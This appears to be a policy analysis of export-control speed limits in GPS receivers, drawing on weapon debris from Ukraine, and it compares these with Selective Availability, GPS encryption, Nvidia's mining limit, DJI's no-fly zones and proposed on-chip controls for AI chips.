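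The war in Ukraine has produced the largest public record of what is inside such weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence service (GUR) publishes a database of the parts it recovers. One entry, GUR's *UAV "GERAN-2" (Shahed-136) Ы-1276*, lists a u-blox NEO-M9N module on the navigation board of a Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone. The same model failed on trizzle's balloon. A Shahed flies low and at roughly 50 m/s, a tenth of the speed limit u-blox gives for similar modules, so its receiver needs no special firmware or unusual setting.

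*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) is the most detailed study. It was written with Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines weapons where they land. Since February 2022, its investigators had inspected hundreds of weapons and recorded well over 12,000 components, including satellite navigation modules. In one sample of 20 Shahed-type drones, they could identify the brand of more than 1,400 components, and all but 15 of these came from companies outside Russia and Iran.

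Very few of the Shahed's parts met the MTCR's thresholds. The drone, with a reported range of up to 2,000 km, falls under the regime's rules for complete systems, but its makers assembled it from parts that anyone could buy. The regime's clause on receivers for unmanned aircraft does little to control these parts, because a general-purpose module becomes a drone part only when the drone's builder installs it.

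Investigators sent more than 1,500 requests to manufacturers to trace parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. Companies and governments often replied that the parts were not under export control when they were sold. In January 2025, one European company explained how its signal relay could have ended up in a North Korean missile. The relay had many civilian uses, and the company mass-produced it without serial numbers, sold it through several distributors and could not follow what later buyers did with it. Hayes reports no evidence that any of the manufacturers knew of the military use before the sale. Investigators usually found that parts were diverted at a distributor or another middleman. But Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence institute, told the BBC in *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* that some exporters did not know who the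 end user was, while others preferred not to ask too many questions.

RUSI researchers took apart 27 modern Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, and found at least 450 types of foreign electronic component, according to *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022). By August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence had counted 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* by B4Ukraine, which campaigns for tougher sanctions. That count covers all kinds of electronics, so it doesn't show how many were GPS receivers.

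Many Russian weapons use Russian satellite receivers that contain foreign chips, rather than complete foreign modules. In July 2022, Conflict Armament Research's teams photographed the circuit boards of one such receiver, the SN-99, from four models of Russian missile. The Kh-59 and Kh-101 cruise missiles use the SN-99. Its maker, KB Navis, had bought navigation equipment from a European subsidiary. Those purchases stopped immediately after the invasion in February 2022, while KB Navis's trade with a company in China increased. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian intelligence found chips branded by three American companies in the satellite receiver of a newer jet-powered drone.

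Russia also has its own factories for this equipment. GPS World's *GLONASS receiver factory targeted by Ukraine* describes a November 2025 strike on a plant in Cheboksary that makes navigation equipment for Shahed drones and Kalibr cruise missiles. A weapons supplier that makes its own receivers can decide whether to include a speed limit. It still needs foreign amplifiers, voltage regulators and processors, but these parts cannot apply a speed limit.

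### Ballistic missiles in the debris

Drones and cruise missiles show how much the limit allowed, but only ballistic missiles can test whether it worked. Russia is a poor test because it has its own satellite navigation system and has belonged to the MTCR since 1995, so nobody could have expected a check in American receivers to restrain it. Its ballistic missiles appear to use satellite navigation. B4Ukraine reports that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, counts the Kometa navigation module among their critical components. Conflict Armament Research's *Russia develops guidance modules for air-dropped munitions* describes a Kometa satellite navigation module in a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, and says the investigators had also found Kometa modules in several drones.

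North Korea is closer to the kind of country the limit was meant for. It has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006 and has no navigation satellites of its own. By April 2025, investigators had documented ten of its KN-23 or KN-24 missiles in Ukraine. The remains of the first came mainly from its navigation system and contained more than 290 identifiable components, all foreign. Investigators have found no evidence that North Korea makes chips for its weapons.

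Hayes traces two parts found in these missiles' navigation systems. A European company made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and legally exported both to a distributor in Hong Kong. The recorded customers were wholesalers in mainland China. One of them had taken part in trade fairs between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly visited the company.

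These finds show that North Korea can buy the electronics a satellite receiver needs, but its missiles may not have one, since an inertial navigation system uses many of the same chips. If the missiles do have a receiver, North Korea could have bought a finished one abroad without the limit, removed the limit from an ordinary one or built its own. Only the first case would show that the export rule had failed.

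The wreckage in Ukraine does not show whether the limit kept satellite navigation out of Iran's ballistic missiles. The investigators' list of 13 missile models has 12 Russian entries and one North Korean, and the Iranian weapons they examined were all drones. Over the three years before the study, the only non-Iranian companies and people that the US Treasury sanctioned for supporting Iran's ballistic missile programme were in China and Hong Kong. This evidence is indirect: it shows that Iran had suppliers outside the MTCR, but not that they sold it receivers.

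### Did the limit raise costs or guard a minor route?

The case for the limit is that a control can be useful even if it can be defeated. Gormley and McMahon argue that export controls can only slow the spread of cruise missiles, but the delay raises the buyer's cost and risk and gives other countries time to prepare defences. The same reasoning applies to receivers for ballistic missiles. In the early 1990s, a small missile programme could buy an ordinary GPS receiver cheaply, but the limit made it much less useful in flight. The programme could get around the limit by persuading a manufacturer to remove it, finding an engineer who could do so, or developing its own receiver. Each option took time, and approaching a manufacturer could attract the attention of an intelligence service.

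The limit may also have hindered test flights. A cheap receiver that worked through the whole burn would have let engineers compare a missile's actual speed and path with the planned ones. Without one, they needed radar, cameras or their own sensors. No source estimates how much this data would have helped, but it could have mattered more to an inexperienced team than a 20% improvement in the finished weapon's CEP.

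However, few missile programmes had both the ability to use a civilian receiver and the need for one. A country with basic Scuds gained little from GPS because of the missiles' engines and warheads. A country with advanced missiles gained a lot, but was also more likely to have engineers who could build a receiver. Gormley and McMahon warn more generally against judging a threat by the availability of single components. In their view, the main difference between industrial and developing countries was the ability to combine components into a reliable weapon.

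The limit was therefore most likely to work against programmes that were advanced in rocketry but still weak in electronics. There may have been a few of these in the 1990s, but the number must have fallen as university groups learned to build receivers that work in orbit. The limit probably did no more than cause some delay and inconvenience to a small number of ballistic missile programmes, mostly in its first two decades.

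The rest of the MTCR has a better claim to success than the receiver limit. According to Gormley and McMahon, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Iraq had apparently ended ballistic missile programmes by 1995, and the regime had helped to derail some programmes. Its controls also cover engines, propellants, structural materials and complete missiles, which are harder for a country to do without than a GPS receiver. Iraq's programme ended after a war. The speed limit in receivers didn't decide any of these cases, and by 1995 it had been part of the regime for a few years at most.

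The limit also took only a few lines of firmware and did little harm beyond the loss of some balloon data, so even a slight chance of delaying one dangerous missile programme could justify it. But the limit is not a reason to worry less about GPS-guided weapons.

After 2022, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States drew up the Common High Priority List, which identifies, by customs code, ordinary goods that Russia's weapons industry needs. The list covers more than 90% of the components in Hayes's samples from the Kh-69 cruise missile, Shahed-type drones and North Korean missiles. It is a guide to which sales exporters should check more carefully. It sets no speed limits and isn't itself a licensing rule. Hayes thinks it is too early to say how well the list works and warns that many of the goods come from countries that don't apply it.

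### The missing comparison

The limit's effect is hard to measure because there is no natural comparison group to show what missile programmes would have done without it. Several American manufacturers adopted limits at around the same time, and a country that could not buy an unrestricted American receiver was usually under many other export restrictions. GPS itself was only just becoming fully operational. A programme that did not use satellite guidance in 1995 may have lacked a receiver, the skill to integrate one, or confidence that the United States would leave the signal on in a war.

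Wreckage is also biased evidence, because it includes parts that reached a weapon but not purchases that failed. It comes from three countries with long experience of getting around sanctions, whereas the limit was most likely to stop a smaller programme that may never have fired a missile. Conflict Armament Research's teams see only part of what Ukraine recovers, often in poor condition. They identify components mainly from their markings, which can't show what firmware a receiver ran.

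Several kinds of evidence could reduce the uncertainty. Manufacturers and licensing officials could publish records of the requests for unrestricted receivers that they refused. Engineers from an abandoned missile programme could say whether they tried civilian receivers and what happened when the missile passed 515 m/s. A working receiver from a North Korean or Iranian ballistic missile would be more direct evidence, because a laboratory could simulate the satellite signals it would receive on a climbing rocket and check whether it kept reporting its position.

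## How have other limits on devices and signals lasted?

The receiver limit has stayed in ordinary products for about three decades, but few owners have had any reason to remove it. Four other limits faced more pressure. Two acted on the GPS signal itself: Selective Availability, which made the civilian signal less accurate, and the encryption of the military signal. The other two, Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining in its graphics cards and the no-fly zones in DJI's drones, were in consumer products. Only the encryption is still fully in force.

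### Selective Availability

From 1990 to 2000 the United States deliberately put errors into the civilian GPS signal, because the Pentagon wanted its own forces to have a more accurate position than an enemy with a shop-bought receiver. *The Global Positioning System: A Shared National Asset* (National Research Council, 1995) describes two techniques. The main one, clock dither, varied the frequency of each satellite's clock so that the timing code went out slightly early or late, by a constantly changing amount. The other broadcast false orbit data, so that receivers miscalculated the satellite's position.

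According to Pace and colleagues, the horizontal accuracy promised to civilians worsened from 20–30 m to 100 m (95% of the time). The errors changed in a way that prevented civilian users from quickly averaging them out. Military receivers held a key that let them calculate and subtract the errors.

Civilians had no key, but they could measure the errors. Suppose a surveyor puts a reference receiver at a point whose position is already known, and a second receiver is working nearby. For satellite *i*, the two pseudoranges are

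reference: ρᵢ = dᵢ + c·b + eᵢ

user: ρᵢ′ = dᵢ′ + c·b′ + eᵢ

where d is the true distance to the satellite, b is the receiver's clock error and eᵢ is the error from the dither. Both receivers pick up the same signal from the same clock, so eᵢ is the same in both equations. The reference receiver knows its own position and can calculate dᵢ. It subtracts dᵢ from its measurement and broadcasts the remainder, c·b + eᵢ, as a correction. When the user subtracts the correction, eᵢ disappears. The reference receiver's clock error is the same for every satellite, so it simply merges with the user's own clock error, which the user's receiver has to solve for anyway.

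The errors from false orbit data cancel less completely, because the two receivers see the satellite from slightly different directions. The leftover error is at most roughly the orbit error multiplied by the distance between the receivers and divided by the distance to the satellite. With an orbit error of 100 m and receivers 100 km apart, that is about half a metre.

This technique is called differential GPS. The dither made it more demanding because corrections soon went out of date. Officials had discussed a typical limit of 8 mm/s² on the error's acceleration. At that limit, a correction that includes both the error and its rate of change can drift by 20 cm in about seven seconds. The National Research Council calculates that the same drift takes about 22 minutes with the dither off. While the dither was on, reference stations had to send corrections every few seconds, which an ordinary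 radio link could easily handle.

The Pentagon knew about differential GPS, but its representatives told the National Research Council committee that adversaries were more likely to use the plain civilian signal because it took less skill, and that US forces could jam or destroy reference stations in a war. The committee disagreed. A station was small, took less than an hour to install and could transmit in short bursts at low power, so it would be hard to find. Commercial and government networks already gave accuracies approaching 1 m in most populated parts of the world. The committee thought an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also set up a reference station or use an existing network. Pace and colleagues add that the restriction may have encouraged the spread of differential GPS by giving civilians a reason to pay for corrections.

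### Who wanted it gone

By the mid-1990s, much of the US government opposed Selective Availability. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were building networks to correct the errors the Pentagon was inserting. The aviation agency awarded a $475 million contract for its network in 1995, according to *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026), an analysis of why the restriction ended. The networks also had other purposes, such as warning pilots of faulty signals, so ending the restriction would not have saved their whole cost.

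Manufacturers expected to sell more receivers without the restriction. The best-known forecast put the market at $42 billion with it and $64 billion without it, about 50% more. Porteous and Kaplan date the forecast to 1994, but Dyment's report (1995), in *Appendix E Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton*, is dated 1 May 1995 and covers only North America. The National Research Council gives the figures as the market "by the year 2004", which could mean annual sales. But Dyment's charts show cumulative totals for 1994 to 2003, so the figures are probably ten-year totals too. This also fits the official *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* from 2000, which put the worldwide market at just over $8 billion a year.

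Even the Pentagon sometimes had to suspend or reduce the restriction. Only the National Command Authority (the president and the secretary of defence) could change its level. The restriction began on 25 March 1990, but the Pentagon suspended it that September, before the Gulf War, and did not restore it until July 1991. US forces relied on civilian receivers, which the errors would have affected as much as the enemy's. The official dates contradict Porteous and Kaplan, who describe the soldiers' civilian receivers as degraded during the war. The Pentagon also lowered the errors during the initial occupation of Haiti.

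### Jamming as a substitute

The National Research Council recommended ending Selective Availability at once and instead jamming GPS in war zones, which means transmitting noise on the signal's frequency so that nearby receivers lose it. The council's committee noted that even the degraded signal, accurate to 100 m, was good enough for attacking a city. Jamming could deny an enemy all satellite navigation in the area, including differential GPS and Russia's GLONASS. It also would not affect users elsewhere, whereas Selective Availability reduced accuracy worldwide to hinder an enemy in one place.

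But jamming the civilian signal could also hurt US forces. Military receivers normally found that signal first and used it to locate the encrypted one. The civilian code repeats every thousandth of a second and has about a thousand possible alignments, which a receiver can test quickly. The military code lasts a week and has about 6 trillion possible alignments. If jamming blocked the civilian signal, a military receiver without an accurate time could struggle to find the military signal. The committee wanted receivers that could find the military code directly, and thought the technology was ready.

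Congress also pushed for a substitute for Selective Availability. The *Defense Authorization Conference Report* banned Selective Availability after 1 May 1996, but the ban would lapse if the Pentagon submitted a plan for improving GPS that included ways to deny it to hostile forces. In March 1996 President Clinton committed the government to ending the restriction within a decade, with yearly reviews from 2000.

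In December 1998 the Pentagon began planning to stop degrading GPS signals, and it finished its decisive test shortly before February 2000. Clinton announced the end of the degradation on 1 May, and the operators set the errors to zero at midnight GMT. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) cited threat assessments that found the change would have minimal impact on national security, and a demonstrated ability to deny GPS region by region. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, said "I will not get into that here" when reporters at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) asked him how regional denial would work.

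Money said the timing depended only on having a tested way to counter an enemy's use of GPS. Reporters suggested other reasons, including a radio conference the following week and the approaching end of Clinton's presidency, but Money denied that the conference played any part. Porteous and Kaplan think the Pentagon also gained politically, because opening the civilian signal helped justify spending on a new military one. The test dates support Money's account but don't rule out this political motive. The official Q&A gives the growth of differential GPS as another factor.

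The satellites could still degrade the signal after 2000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation* reported that in 2007 a government advisory board objected to plans to keep this feature in the next generation, GPS III, because it made other countries wary of relying on GPS. That September the government decided to buy the new satellites without it. The official page *Selective Availability* says this will make the 2000 decision to stop degrading the signal permanent.

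Porteous and Kaplan, who were looking for lessons for AI policy, don't regard Selective Availability as a failure, because they think it gave the military time to develop something better. That is a fair description of its first few years. By 1995, however, the National Research Council judged its effectiveness "severely limited", so for much of the decade the restriction made civilian GPS less accurate even though a capable enemy could avoid it.

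### Encryption of the military signal

The design of the military's P-code was not secret at first, so civilian manufacturers could build receivers for it. Encryption replaces the P-code with a secret version, the Y-code. According to the National Research Council, encryption has been on since 31 January 1994, apart from short interruptions for special purposes.

Without the key, a receiver can't generate its own copy of the Y-code, so it has nothing to line up with the incoming signal. A reference receiver at a known position doesn't help, because knowing the position doesn't reveal the code. Selective Availability only added an error to a signal that civilians could still use, and anyone who knew their own position could work out the error.

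Approved receivers store the key in a security module. In the 1990s the military had to deliver new keys by hand, which the council's committee called laborious. Later modules can accept encrypted keys over ordinary communication channels. Keys need regular replacement, so a stolen receiver should lose access to the encrypted signal once its keys expire. Unlike a speed check in firmware, this system makes military receivers expensive and requires a permanent organisation to manage the keys.

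Surveying receivers have a well-known way to use the encrypted signals without knowing the code. The satellites send the same encrypted code on two frequencies, and the receivers compare the two to measure how much the upper atmosphere has delayed the signal, which is one of the main sources of error in precise surveying. These "codeless" methods are much more useful for surveying than for guiding missiles, because they need a strong signal and, as the National Research Council notes, work poorly when the receiver is moving or under trees.

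The United States has chosen to tolerate this leak. International timekeeping now depends partly on codeless methods. *On the preparations for the possible discontinuation of GPS signals semi-codeless tracking* (2025), a recommendation by the CCTF, an international committee on time measurement, cites an American commitment to preserve the signal features these methods need. The commitment lasts until at least two years after 24 satellites are fully broadcasting a newer civilian signal. The new civilian signals also reduce demand for the military one, because they let ordinary receivers correct for the atmosphere directly.

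No one is publicly known to have broken the encryption itself. A government that had broken it would have good reason to keep quiet, which weakens the evidence that the encryption has held. Still, civilian manufacturers would have gained a lot from full access to the code in the 1990s, and they settled for codeless methods.

Encryption restricts access to the signal, but it can't stop an enemy from jamming it. Concern about jamming and about spoofing, the broadcast of false signals, led the United States to start developing a new military signal, M-code, in 1999, according to Breaking Defense (2026). M-code puts its power on either side of the civilian signal's central frequency, so US forces can more easily jam the civilian signal while still using their own. Progress has been slow, and in April 2026 the Pentagon cancelled the control system meant to run M-code fully because the programme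 could not deliver what was needed in time at an acceptable risk, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). By then the system had cost $6.3 billion, according to Porteous and Kaplan. Replacing Selective Availability with jamming and a stronger military signal was therefore far more expensive than switching it off.

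### Nvidia's mining limit

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of graphics cards. Miners earned new coins by running huge numbers of repetitive calculations, which graphics cards did well. Nvidia, the leading designer of graphics chips, wanted more of its consumer cards to reach gamers and was launching a separate line of processors for miners. On 18 February, it announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The card went on sale a week later.

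The limit relied on the card's firmware and on the driver, the program on the owner's computer that operates the card. Nvidia said the chip, firmware and driver checked one another, so changing the driver alone would not remove the limit. But in March the company itself released a test driver that restored full speed on the RTX 3060 in some computers. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already made copies. In May the company announced that new batches of several other models would have the limit too.

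Programmers outside the company then recovered the lost speed in stages. The figures are approximate and varied between cards.

| Date | Share of full Ethereum mining speed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 50% | Nvidia's limit at launch |
| March 2021 | Up to 100%, on the RTX 3060 only | Nvidia's own test driver |
| August 2021 | 70% | Independent mining software |
| May 2022 | 100% | Independent mining software |

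Miners could earn more by installing such software, without buying more hardware. A business with 1,000 limited cards earned about as much as one with 500 unrestricted cards, but if software raised its cards to 70% of full speed, it earned as much as one with 700. Only a few programmers had to find a way around the limit, because everyone else could download the result. In early 2022, hackers who had stolen internal data from Nvidia demanded, among other things, that the company remove the limit.

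The limit lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. A driver Nvidia released the following month reportedly no longer applied it. By then miners had been able to mine at full speed for about four months.

Still, outside programmers took about 15 months to recover the full speed, a period that covered most of the mining boom. A company that only wanted to get through a temporary shortage might consider that a partial success. It is much harder to tell how many extra cards reached players, because cards remained scarce throughout 2021 and Ethereum's price, chip supply and Nvidia's mining processors also affected the market.

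### DJI's no-fly zones

Around 2013, the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, began building no-fly zones around airports into its products. The software compares the drone's satellite position with a stored map and prevents the drone from taking off inside a restricted zone or flying into one. After a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company added a zone over central Washington. A later version let registered owners unlock some zones themselves and apply to DJI for permission to fly in others.

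American law did not require manufacturers to include these zones. They annoyed some hobbyists, and by 2017 sellers were offering modifications that removed them. The zones also caused problems for professional pilots and emergency services, who might have official permission to fly somewhere but still need DJI to unlock the drone.

DJI eventually removed most of the restrictions itself. It did so in Britain and several European Union countries in January 2024, and announced the same change for the United States on 13 January 2025. In former no-fly zones, pilots now get a warning they can dismiss, based on official maps from the Federal Aviation Administration. DJI argued that the law makes the pilot responsible for where a drone flies, and that waiting for the company to unlock a zone had delayed legitimate flights. It also pointed to newer safeguards, including the requirement for most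 drones to broadcast their identity and location.

Four days before the American announcement, a drone hit a firefighting plane over the Los Angeles wildfires, leaving a hole in its wing and putting it out of service. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change and said there was good evidence that the zones had made flying safer. DJI was facing a possible ban in the United States, but it denied that politics had influenced the decision.

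Most owners never used the modifications, so they don't explain why the zones ended. DJI had to keep the map up to date, handle requests to unlock zones and deal with frustrated customers, and it could stop without breaking any law.

### What distinguishes the limits that held

| Limit | Where it sits or sat | Who could change it | Who wanted it gone | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
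| Receiver limit | Receiver firmware | Manufacturer | Builders of satellites and research rockets, some balloonists | About three decades so far | Still in many ordinary receivers |
| Selective Availability | Satellites | President and secretary of defence | Civilian users, manufacturers, civilian agencies | 1990–2000, with a break of about ten months | Differential GPS weakened it, then regional jamming replaced it |
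| Military signal encryption | Signal, with keys in approved receivers | US military | Adversaries; some surveyors and scientists | Since January 1994 | Still in force |
| Nvidia's mining limit | Card firmware and driver | Nvidia | Miners | 6 months until partial recovery, 15 until full recovery | Independent software, then the end of Ethereum mining |
| DJI's no-fly zones | Drone software and map | DJI | Professional pilots, emergency services, hobbyists | About 2013 to 2024–25 in Europe and the United States | DJI's own decision |

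The two limits that held did so for different reasons. Encryption has withstood determined opponents because they can buy a receiver, take it apart and rewrite its firmware, and still not have the key they need. Nvidia's customers already owned a chip that could mine at full speed, so they only had to get past the software that slowed it down. Selective Availability had a similar weakness, because civilians could correct the signal they received.

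The receiver limit resembles Nvidia's limit much more than encryption, since both use only software to restrict hardware that can often do more. It has lasted longer mainly because few people gain from removing it. Miners earned money from every extra calculation, but phone owners have no use for a receiver that works at 600 m/s. Most people who do need a fast receiver build satellites, and they can buy one legally.

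However, a limit can fail even when there is a legal way to get the unrestricted version. Nvidia sold processors to miners and DJI unlocked drones for approved pilots, but neither company's limit lasted. Miners still wanted to use the consumer cards they had, and DJI dropped its limit partly because the unlocking system was a burden.

The maker's incentives also matter. Export law gives receiver manufacturers a reason to keep a check that costs them almost nothing, whereas DJI had continuing costs and no legal penalty for dropping its limits. Selective Availability shows that a government can also drop a restriction when it burdens the government's own agencies and there is another way to meet the same need.

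## How would a built-in limit on AI chips work, and does the GPS case support it?

Most proposals for limiting AI chips use one of four designs: selling slower versions abroad, capping the links between chips, making a chip depend on an expiring licence, or checking which country a chip is in. The GPS case partly supports the idea, since manufacturers have kept a limit in ordinary receivers for decades because export law rewarded them for it and few customers noticed. But the GPS case gives little reason to expect a limit to hold when owners would gain a lot by removing it, as many buyers of AI chips would.

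AI chips are processors that do the huge number of calculations needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and a company training a leading model may use more than 100,000 of them together. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An on-chip mechanism is a feature in such a chip or its firmware that restricts the chip's use or reports on it.

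### Slower chips for export

American rules require a licence to export AI chips above certain performance levels, so a designer can sell a slower version that falls below them. Nvidia did this for the Chinese market with the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department tightened its rules in October 2023. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, says the change was meant to fix "perceived shortcomings". Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules.

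The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, which argues against selling the H20 to China, reports that three Chinese firms ordered over 1.3 million of the chips for more than $16 billion, or about $12,000 each. Delivery would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. The Institute wanted the government to plan further ahead and update its export controls faster.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers subject to a 25% fee, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that officials would struggle to check whether buyers were meeting the licence conditions once the chips were in China. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, and Congress was close to imposing a block of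 at least 18 months on sales of the next generation, Blackwell.

Of the four designs, slower export chips are the closest match to the receiver limit, because in both cases the maker changed a product to keep it out of a controlled class. The chip limit can be harder to undo, though. Firmware can't restore circuits that the maker left out or permanently disabled, whereas a receiver's electronics can often work well beyond its limit.

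Chip makers and receiver makers have different commercial incentives, though. Few receiver customers wanted to go faster than 515 m/s, so makers could set a stricter limit than the law required. Buyers of AI chips pay for performance, which gives Nvidia a reason to get as close to the threshold as it can. Regulators revised the chip rules after a year, while the speed threshold for receivers stayed at 515 m/s for about two decades.

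A buyer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity. Extra receivers don't help a missile, because they all stop working at the same speed.

### Caps on the links between chips

To train a large model, engineers split the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. If the links between chips are slow, the chips sit idle most of the time. A cap on the speed of these links could therefore let customers use powerful chips in small groups but prevent them from training a leading model.

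*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of such a limit. In a "fixed set", the maker joins chips into a pod where they communicate at full speed, but restricts the pod's connection to anything outside. In the other, each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with a certain number of authorised chips, which a regulator could later raise or lower.

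Nvidia's H100 chip already has fast links within a pod, but no restriction on connections outside the pod. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates link caps built into chips as speculative and external limits on cluster size as achievable in the near term. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so a fixed set of chips would need a secure way to accept replacements.

The main technical threat to link caps is that engineers may learn to train models with less communication. Suppose two pods must exchange 1 terabyte of results after every training step. This takes 10 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second, but about 17 minutes over one capped at 1 gigabyte a second. If a new method lets the pods exchange results only once every 100 steps, the capped link adds an average of 10 seconds a step, the same as the fast link did with an exchange after every step.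 O’Gara and colleagues expect such methods to be a growing challenge for link caps. They also note that an attacker might need to compromise only a few devices to bridge otherwise separate clusters.

The receiver limit is easier to make effective in both respects. A receiver can apply the limit using only its own measurements, but a chip or network switch may detect only the devices connected directly to it, so it can't easily determine the size of the whole cluster. Missile designers also can't find a way to give a ballistic missile the same range at a much lower speed.

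### Licences that run out

A chip could also require a digital licence that allows it to do a fixed amount of work. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter on the chip counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, as a rough measure of how many operations the chip has performed.

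The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key stored where the owner can't change it. The licence names a single chip, so the owner can't use it on another. It also carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence with a number lower than the last one it used, which prevents the owner from reusing old licences. Intel already uses a similar principle to sell licences that unlock certain functions of a chip.

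A simpler, related design is a fixed ceiling on how much computation a chip can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such ceilings, with an international body to set them and certify the hardware. This is the closest equivalent to the GPS cut-off at 515 m/s. However, the paper acknowledges that users could get around a ceiling by splitting a task among several chips.

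CNAS says licensing need not give anyone the power to switch off chips at will, since a chip would keep working until it used up its allowance. Issuing a new licence could also require the agreement of several governments and companies. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers politics the main obstacle to remote control of chips, because many countries would not accept a foreign authority with that much leverage over them.

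Licences and the encryption of the military GPS signal both depend on a secret key, but an attacker could get around a licence without the key by disabling the throttle. An AI chip without a licence has everything it needs to calculate, and only the meter and throttle hold it back, whereas a receiver can't use the military signal without the key. In this respect a licence is more like the receiver limit or Nvidia's mining limit, though a well-protected throttle in hardware would be much harder to remove than a check in firmware.

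*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether firmware updates could add licences to existing chips. It judges such licences very unlikely to be secure against governments, although security cameras or other ways to reveal tampering might help where inspectors have access. A licensing system also needs an organisation to issue licences for as long as the chips are in use, whereas the GPS limit needs no further work once the receiver's maker has written the firmware.

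### Checking where a chip is

The fourth design, location verification, is mainly meant to catch smugglers. CNAS describes one who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. He installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A single inspection could not have caught this, but regular location checks might have.

GPS is poorly suited to checking a chip's location because its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, and an owner could feed the chip false ones. Most proposals instead use a server at a known place to measure how quickly the chip answers a message. The server sends a challenge over the internet, and the chip signs it with its own private key and returns it.

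A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km/s and has to go out and back, so

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

If a reply arrives after 20 ms, the chip is therefore at most 200,000 km/s × 0.020 s / 2 = 2,000 km from the server. The table also gives the distances for a radio link, whose signals travel at nearly 300,000 km/s.

| Reply time | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance by radio |
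|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 35 ms | 3,500 km | 5,250 km |
| 45 ms | 4,500 km | 6,750 km |

CNAS gives the example of a server in Australia checking chips in Indonesia. Darwin, in northern Australia, is about 2,700 km from Jakarta and 4,100 km from Hainan, in southern China. If a chip answers a server in Darwin within 35 ms by fibre, it can't be in Hainan. But cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. If a chip in Jakarta takes 45 ms to answer, the server can't rule out Hainan, and an honest owner comes under suspicion.

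Speeding up the reply is more useful to a smuggler than delaying it, which only makes the chip look further away. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a satellite link or a private cable could carry the reply faster than a regulator expects. If the regulator allows for signals travelling at radio speed, a 35 ms reply no longer rules out Hainan, so servers need to be close to the data centres they check. At 2 ms, the maximum distances for fibre and radio differ by only 100 km.

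The check also fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key. Another device could then answer from Jakarta while the real chip worked in China.

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The publication Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. The first estimate presumably assumes a smaller scheme or existing servers. Both estimates are very small compared with $16 billion of H20 orders.

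Unlike the receiver limit, location verification sends information to an authority. A limited receiver shuts off at high speed without anyone else finding out. A location check leaves the chip running, but officials can use the result to identify which customer to investigate, including when a customer's chips stop responding.

A stricter version would make the chip slow down unless it could prove it was outside a restricted area. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could go further and require new chips to prove their location to work at all. This is closer to the limit in GPS receivers, but it gives people a much stronger reason to tamper with the chip. CNAS notes that automatic throttling would need far better protection on the chip than a check that only reports.

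### American law in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of tracking a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

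In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill, which had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A few weeks earlier, the Trump administration had discussed the Act and two related bills with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

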